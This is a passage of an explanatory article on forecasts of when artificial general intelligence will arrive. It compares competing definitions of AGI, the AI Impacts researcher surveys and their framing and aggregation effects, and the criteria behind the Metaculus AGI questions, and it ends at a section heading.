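# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? Why estimates differ, and what the 2023 OpenAI board crisis did to them

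## What AGI means and how its date is forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or checks spelling. According to *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. Several companies now openly aim to build AGI, and governments and investors, as well as researchers, now ask when it will arrive.

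Current forecasts vary widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 50% chance that a system meeting four conditions, including robotic skill, would exist by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

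### What a system would have to do

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets no limit on cost and no threshold for "most". Much valuable work is physical, but it is unclear whether the definition covers it. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company did not mean to include physical work. They also see a problem with measuring AGI by economic value, because a system creates value only once people use it, and law or custom might prevent that for years after the system could do the work. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI.

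The best-known surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding definition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The definition does not exclude physical labour, and the questionnaire's milestones included folding laundry and wiring a new house. They asked separately about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although the two events look almost identical, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

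HLMI also has an older and weaker meaning. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet that standard while costing more than human workers and failing at many jobs. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Sarma and colleagues give the older wording when they discuss Grace and colleagues' results.

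Some forecasters compare AI with the best human specialists instead. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed the term top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, for systems that beat top experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, work at least twice as fast and stay within a factor of five on cost. The experts in this comparison may use only AI tools that existed by January 2023. Without that rule, an expert could tie with the AI by handing it every task, which would make the comparison meaningless. Greenblatt's first version required the AI to be "2x cheaper", but he dropped this because he expected wages to fall and computing prices to rise until employers had little preference between the two.

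One commenter raised a harder problem: an engineer deep in the computing supply chain knows things about one particular operation that an AI could learn only with, say, a month of help on the job. Under a strict reading of the definition, TED-AI could therefore arrive long after AI outdoes people at every task that matters. Greenblatt replied that he now leaves such job-specific experience out of the comparison, which brings the threshold closer even though his view of the technology hasn't changed.

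*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with no economic criterion. It scores models using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition built on more than a century of test data, and each ability counts for 10% of the total. The ten include mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems and storing new long-term memories. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, which limits a model's total to 90% whatever its other scores.

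In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that their definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. They grade a system on its performance compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and on its generality, the range of tasks it handles at that standard. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert AGI" the 90th and "Virtuoso AGI" the 99th, while a superintelligence outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level below Competent, at "Emerging AGI".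 To qualify for a level, a system must be able to learn new tasks, but it need not do physical work. It can qualify through a demonstration, without being put on the market. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to give a very capable system little freedom to act.

Morris and colleagues judge that most older definitions correspond to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Virtuoso AGI. OpenAI's charter names no percentile, so a reader could reasonably place its definition lower. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and how many of them a system must master, guessing only that the share will be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and proposed five. Google DeepMind returned to measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward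 AGI* (2026), with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Physical work | Cost | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Unclear | No condition | Not stated |
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| FAOL | Human workers, in every occupation | Not excluded | Cheaper than people | Not required |
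| TED-AI | Top experts, at virtually all remote work | Not required | Within five times the human cost | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, in ten cognitive abilities | Not required | No condition | Not required |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult, at most cognitive tasks | Not required | No condition | Not required |

### Capability, deployment and social change

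Many forecasts include wide use, which isn't part of these definitions. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. The first is capability, which exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when companies build that capability into widely used products and workflows. The third is social change, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" belongs to this last stage because he defines it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

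Computer scientists usually forecast when AGI will be built, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both are right if a laboratory builds AGI in 2030 and firms need fifteen years to reorganise around it. That would be fairly quick by past standards, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The two forecasts conflict only if the researcher also expects mass automation soon after 2030.

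Electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But trying a chatbot is a far smaller step than rebuilding a firm around one, so ChatGPT's early growth is weak evidence of how long the larger change will take.

Respondents may answer about a different stage from the one specified in the question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some researchers read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Some definitions also combine stages. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a system would be commercially available, so one that a laboratory kept private would not count.

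### Reading a timeline

A timeline should be stated as a probability distribution over years. F(t) is the probability that AGI exists by year t. The median is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. The 10th percentile is the year when F(t) reaches 10%, an early date that the forecaster thinks is unlikely but possible. The forecaster would be surprised if AGI still hadn't arrived by the 90th percentile. If the forecaster puts some probability on AGI never arriving, F(t) levels off below 100% and an average arrival date cannot be calculated, but the median still exists as long as the total chance of arrival is at least 50%.

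Grace and colleagues built such curves from a short questionnaire that gave them three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts from zero and can have a long tail, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average curve reaches 10% in 2027, only about four years after the survey was taken in late 2023, but doesn't reach 50% until 2047. Because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100% eventually, the method can't represent the view that HLMI may never come.

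The same forecast can be reported in ways that seem to conflict. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. One journalist could accurately report that a forecaster with those numbers thinks AGI will come "possibly within three years", because a 25% chance is a serious possibility. Another could accurately report that the same forecaster expects it "not before the 2030s", because the median is 2033 and the odds against arrival by 2029 are three to one. In the full forecast, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, a 25% chance of arriving in 2030–2033, and a 50% chance of arriving later or not at all.

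Comparisons between groups are misleading in the same way when they use different percentiles. 80,000 Hours compares groups of forecasters by their 25% dates, and gives about 2032 for a survey of published AI researchers. Most accounts of that survey quote the median, 2047. Comparing one group's 25% date with another's median could therefore show a fifteen-year disagreement between groups with identical views.

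Many forecasts also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked when this would happen if it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert answered 80% to the first question and, for the second, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Quoting 2050 as the experts' forecast therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach such agreement this century. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition. A forecaster with those numbers gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and reaches even odds in the late 2050s.

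Other conditions concern what governments and companies do. Grace and colleagues told respondents who were asked about HLMI to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment trends will continue, but list tight credit, public backlash and regulation among the things that could end them. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% by 2033 provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past that year. The unconditional chance by 2033 is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, so quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the forecast by ignoring the possible slowdown.

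### The methods behind the dates

The review that Sarma and colleagues published in April 2026 is the most convenient guide to how people arrive at these numbers, but it is more useful for its account of methods than for its figures. Language models drafted most of the prose, and although the researchers say they checked every citation, the review still contains the confusion over HLMI.

Surveys draw on people who know the technology first-hand, but those people have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and small changes in wording shift their answers. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets reward accuracy and respond quickly to news. But they have to define AGI with written criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think such criteria tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the broad concept, which would make the forecast dates too early.

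Other forecasters use data about machines instead of people's opinions. Compute-centric models project when computing power will reach some anchor, typically an estimate of the computation in a human brain. The most influential of them, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), gave a median around 2050. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the biological assumptions can move the result by decades. Trend extrapolation doesn't use brain estimates. It extends trends in measured quantities, such as test scores or the length of task that a model can finish, and assumes that the trend will continue and that the quantity is related to general intelligence.

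Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as an implicit forecast. Large technology firms were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. The paper discounts this signal because the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions too, and a firm may invest out of fear of a competitor without believing that AGI is near.

Surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past several years, and Sarma and colleagues take the agreement between these independent methods as stronger evidence. But the methods seem less independent than that. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers watch the same product releases and read one another's work, so a shared error could move all their forecasts at once. Some dates have also moved later. 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both moved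 back two years in the year before February 2026.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the spread in dates. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, which shows how much the choice of question can change the answer. But 80,000 Hours points out that even when every respondent read the same definition of HLMI, individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years ahead.

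Two groups of proven forecasters gave different dates for AGI even though both used the Metaculus definition. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a close interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and surely explains part of the gap. But the groups also differed in how much they knew about AI and how important they already thought it was, and those differences would remain under any definition.

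Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They attribute the remaining disagreement to substantive disputes about whether larger versions of present systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly the economy will adopt AI, and how fast capabilities will grow once AI does much of the research on AI.

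## Surveys of AI researchers

Polls of computer scientists about human-level machines go back at least to 1972, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie ran one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the older, weaker meaning of "high-level machine intelligence", so its dates are not directly comparable with those from later surveys.

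In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 took part, or about one in five. Zhang's team reworded many of the questions from earlier surveys, including the definition of HLMI, which again makes the dates hard to compare. Finding out whether researchers are changing their minds requires asking similar people the same questions several times.

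### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

In 2016 and 2022, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of those who had published in 2021, because another team was surveying the other half. It ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

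For 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR to its list of publication venues. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent charitable donation, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

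The fieldwork for the 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October. The team sent only advance notices at first, then invited a pilot group on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October. Every answer therefore came before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman that November.

AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

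| Survey | Fieldwork | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 5–24 October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published that figure, and Grace and colleagues later got 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

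The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The larger list of venues doesn't seem to explain the jump. Authors from NeurIPS and ICML made up 58% of the 2023 sample, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who had named a year for a 50% probability of HLMI, and found that chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large (p = .0001).

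The evidence for the further five-year shift by December 2024 is weaker. The response rate had fallen by a third since 2023, and the team had to discard almost a quarter of the replies. A change in who answered could explain part of such a small shift.

Forecasts of distant events also moved much more than forecasts of near ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date came forward by 48 years, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by an average of one year. Respondents already expected most of those tasks within a decade, which left less room for change. Even so, the contrast suggests that researchers' opinions about the distant milestones are not very firm.

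### Every task or every occupation

HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be very close to it. A consistent forecaster would give the two similar dates, but the survey forecasts were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is hard to attribute to different kinds of people answering each question, because Grace and colleagues assigned the question variants at random. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but point to several differences between the questions.

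Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters, but this would explain most of the 69-year gap only if they thought such events very likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, the team asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked each respondent to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing or mathematics were named most often (91 times), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

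Grace and colleagues add that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not tasks. Some may also have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, as the previous section noted. These explanations could all be true, and the surveys do not separate their effects.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another fifteen at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL.

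That gives the HLMI date only weak support. Each answer concerned a single area, whereas HLMI requires success in all of them, which should take longer. The calculation also assumes a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Continued acceleration would make the date earlier.

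Even the earlier of the two dates may be later than the one respondents would give for AGI in the usual sense. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar". HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing, so a respondent who expects AI to outperform people at all office work in the 2030s could still give a much later date for it.

Most people who quote a date from the survey give only the earlier one, for HLMI. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on the AI Impacts website, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

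### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other framing effect comes from asking for the same forecast in two ways. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. The longest fixed period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that results would remain comparable.

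Adamczewski published the median answers to each question in 2023, before any processing.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The two halves of the HLMI column differ because the question was worded differently. Among respondents asked to name the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern after fitting and averaging the answers. The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) for people who named years, and after 34 years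 (2057) for people who named probabilities.

The effect appears in every survey in the series and for narrower questions too. When the team asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when the team asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they give both equal weight. The published estimate of 2047 therefore combines the forecasts of two similar groups whose answers differ by 17 years.

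That difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But both surveys used the two wordings in the same way, so a constant bias would affect them equally and leave the change between them intact. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations shifted toward earlier dates than of any particular year.

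### From individual answers to one date

The gamma curve F(t) that the team fits to each respondent's three points has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Take someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team chooses the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

For N respondents, the average curve is then:

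F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It is not the date the median researcher gave, and no respondent saw the curve the team fitted to their answers.

Adamczewski objects to the fitting method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points but usually misses a third. Squared error also treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, even though the miss at 99% changes the odds much more. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

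When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed. The choice of curve, the most technical part of the method, therefore has little effect on the published dates.

How the analyst combines the curves matters more. If three researchers give HLMI by 2040 a 2%, a 10% and a 90% chance, the median is 10%, but the 90% answer raises the mean to 34%. FAOL answers are similarly lopsided for 2040 and 2060. Most respondents give a probability near 0% and a few give a very high one, which pulls the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, there are two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. A majority consider FAOL almost certain by 2500, but enough people give it a low probability to hold the mean down.

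Averaging years instead of probabilities does not work, because some respondents wrote "never" and the team recorded this as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. The geometric method seems better if the first person has good reasons for such confidence, and worse if they are overconfident. Adamczewski could not apply it directly because many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the whole result.

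He chose the median. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered the two questions versions of the same one.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The table gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116. The larger change, from 2047 to 2073, comes mainly from the pooling, because Adamczewski's other choices barely change the 50% dates when he applies them to HLMI and FAOL separately. Using the median mostly affects the ends of the curve and makes the group look more certain, with 55 years between the 20% and 80% dates instead of 79 for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL.

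Pooling makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it is only right if the two questions are about the same event. If many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two events, and 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is, so 2073 should not replace 2047 as the experts' date. He would prefer people not to quote a single year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

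His clearest improvement is to show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Even for 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording as well as differences of opinion.

The narrow band around the curve in the published charts can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart. The researchers may not realise how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

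### Who replies and who is missing

In 2023, 85% of the people with working addresses did not reply to the survey. A reader of Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who do not worry about AI might have ignored the survey and would have answered differently. The objection is about risk, but it could also apply to dates if people who expect AGI soon are more eager to discuss it.

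Grace replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size, since an analysis of 199 surveys would predict about 10% for one with more than 20,000 invitations. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little reason to take part or refuse because of their opinions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

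She also points out that few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. This helps to answer the charge of bias, but it is also a weakness, because most of the sample had no special interest in the question and gave their forecasts partway through a short questionnaire on many subjects.

Grace and colleagues checked for bias more directly by looking up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, so the shortage of prominent researchers probably didn't move the date much. However, respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected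 HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Such checks cannot detect a difference in opinion between people with the same age, job and region. AI Impacts accepts that some bias may remain, and suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the extra people who respond give different answers.

Few staff of the leading AI companies took part, and this problem is harder to fix. In 2023 people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference Grace and colleagues found. The invitation list also contains only people who publish at the chosen venues, so a higher response rate would not bring in anyone else. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 survey thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because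 their employers have been publishing less and less at those venues.

These missing researchers may know about systems their companies have not released. If that leads them to expect AGI sooner, the published dates are later than AI researchers as a whole expect. But the missing researchers also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress, so including them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

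A milder form of the same problem affects the whole field. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early. People who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to make a career of it, and a higher response rate would not correct for that.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

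Grace and colleagues note that building AI systems and predicting their future are different skills, and they cite research in which experts forecast poorly even in their own subjects. In their own survey, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the timing questions gave probabilities that fell over time. This is impossible, because a machine with a 40% chance of existing by 2033 must have at least a 40% chance of existing by 2043. The team removed those answers.

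The wide disagreement also means that most respondents must be far from the truth. Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate, as it sometimes is when a crowd estimates a quantity. That works when people err in different directions and their errors cancel out. But a change of wording moves the whole group in one direction, and adding more respondents does not remove that bias. The team uses several wordings, which reveals these framing effects, but an average over four versions of a question is accurate only if their biases happen to balance.

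Grace's broader defence is that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI. She argues in the *FAQ* that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. On this view, the surveys can show that many researchers take the possibility of AGI within a few decades seriously, but not whether 2042 is a better estimate than 2060.

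### Old answers

The most recent AI Impacts forecast was also 21 months old when it appeared. Respondents gave the date of 2042 in December 2024, so they could not take account of anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. The HLMI date had moved forward by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and opinion could easily have moved as far again before the 2024 results appeared.

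The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

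On those figures, the median respondent expected AGI by 2031 at the latest, more than a decade before the AI Impacts date for HLMI. Much of the difference must come from the poll's definition of AGI, which does not mention cost or physical work and does not require success at every task. The sample is also tiny, and respondents needed only to have published or contributed to papers on AI, even ones that had not passed peer review. The poll is too weak to show how far researchers' expected dates have moved since December 2024, but it gives no sign that they have moved later.

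## Forecasting panels and question platforms

The AI Impacts surveys take one set of answers from each respondent, and those answers can be old by the time they are published. Question platforms and standing panels can stay more current because the same people update their forecasts over time. Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, has collected dates for AGI since 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and has questioned a panel of experts since 2025.

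### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, according to the site's *Less Noise, More Truth*. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over future years. The site combines these curves into a "Community Prediction", which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This is meant to follow real changes of opinion without letting a few extreme forecasts dominate.

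Metaculus has weighted newer forecasts much more heavily than older ones, numbering the current forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and giving each a weight proportional to e^√n. With four forecasts, the newest gets 37% of the weight and the oldest 14%. With 1,900, about as many as the main AGI question has attracted, the newest 100 get roughly 70%.

The number of forecasters shown next to an AGI date is therefore a poor guide to how many people determine it. The date can also change because different people visited the page, even if nobody revised their view.

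Metaculus users don't forecast independently either. The site hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence the rest. But the AGI questions opened in 2020, so anyone who answers now can see the crowd's predicted date first.

### The conditions behind the two AGI dates

Metaculus asks about AGI twice, with different tests. The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which the user Anthony (2020) opened in January of that year. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

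- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation, at the standard of the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
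- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while playing. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

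The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Its tasks only have to be ones that some humans can do. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who ask questions designed to expose a machine. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built from many academic and professional subjects. Finally, it must score highly on its first attempts at interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

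Some of these conditions could delay the date until long after AI can do most intellectual work. A company has little commercial reason to make its best model learn a 1980s video game from scratch, or to let it pose as a human for two hours. The web text used to train models probably includes more than ten SAT papers, so someone might have to train a system specially to meet a strict reading of that condition. In Manifold's prediction market on the easier question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified" rule. The model car could also delay the harder question's date, since a system might be able to do every office job but not control a robot's hands.

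Other conditions could make a date earlier. The long Turing test and the model car test each require only one demonstration, and the rules accept one that is "sufficiently similar". A team could try to pass the model car test with a robot trained mainly to assemble kits. According to a forum post summarised by Longterm Wiki, a system could also pass every test and still not act independently enough to replace human workers. The Metaculus dates could therefore be earlier or later than the arrival of AGI as most people understand it, by an unknown amount.

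### How the Metaculus dates have moved

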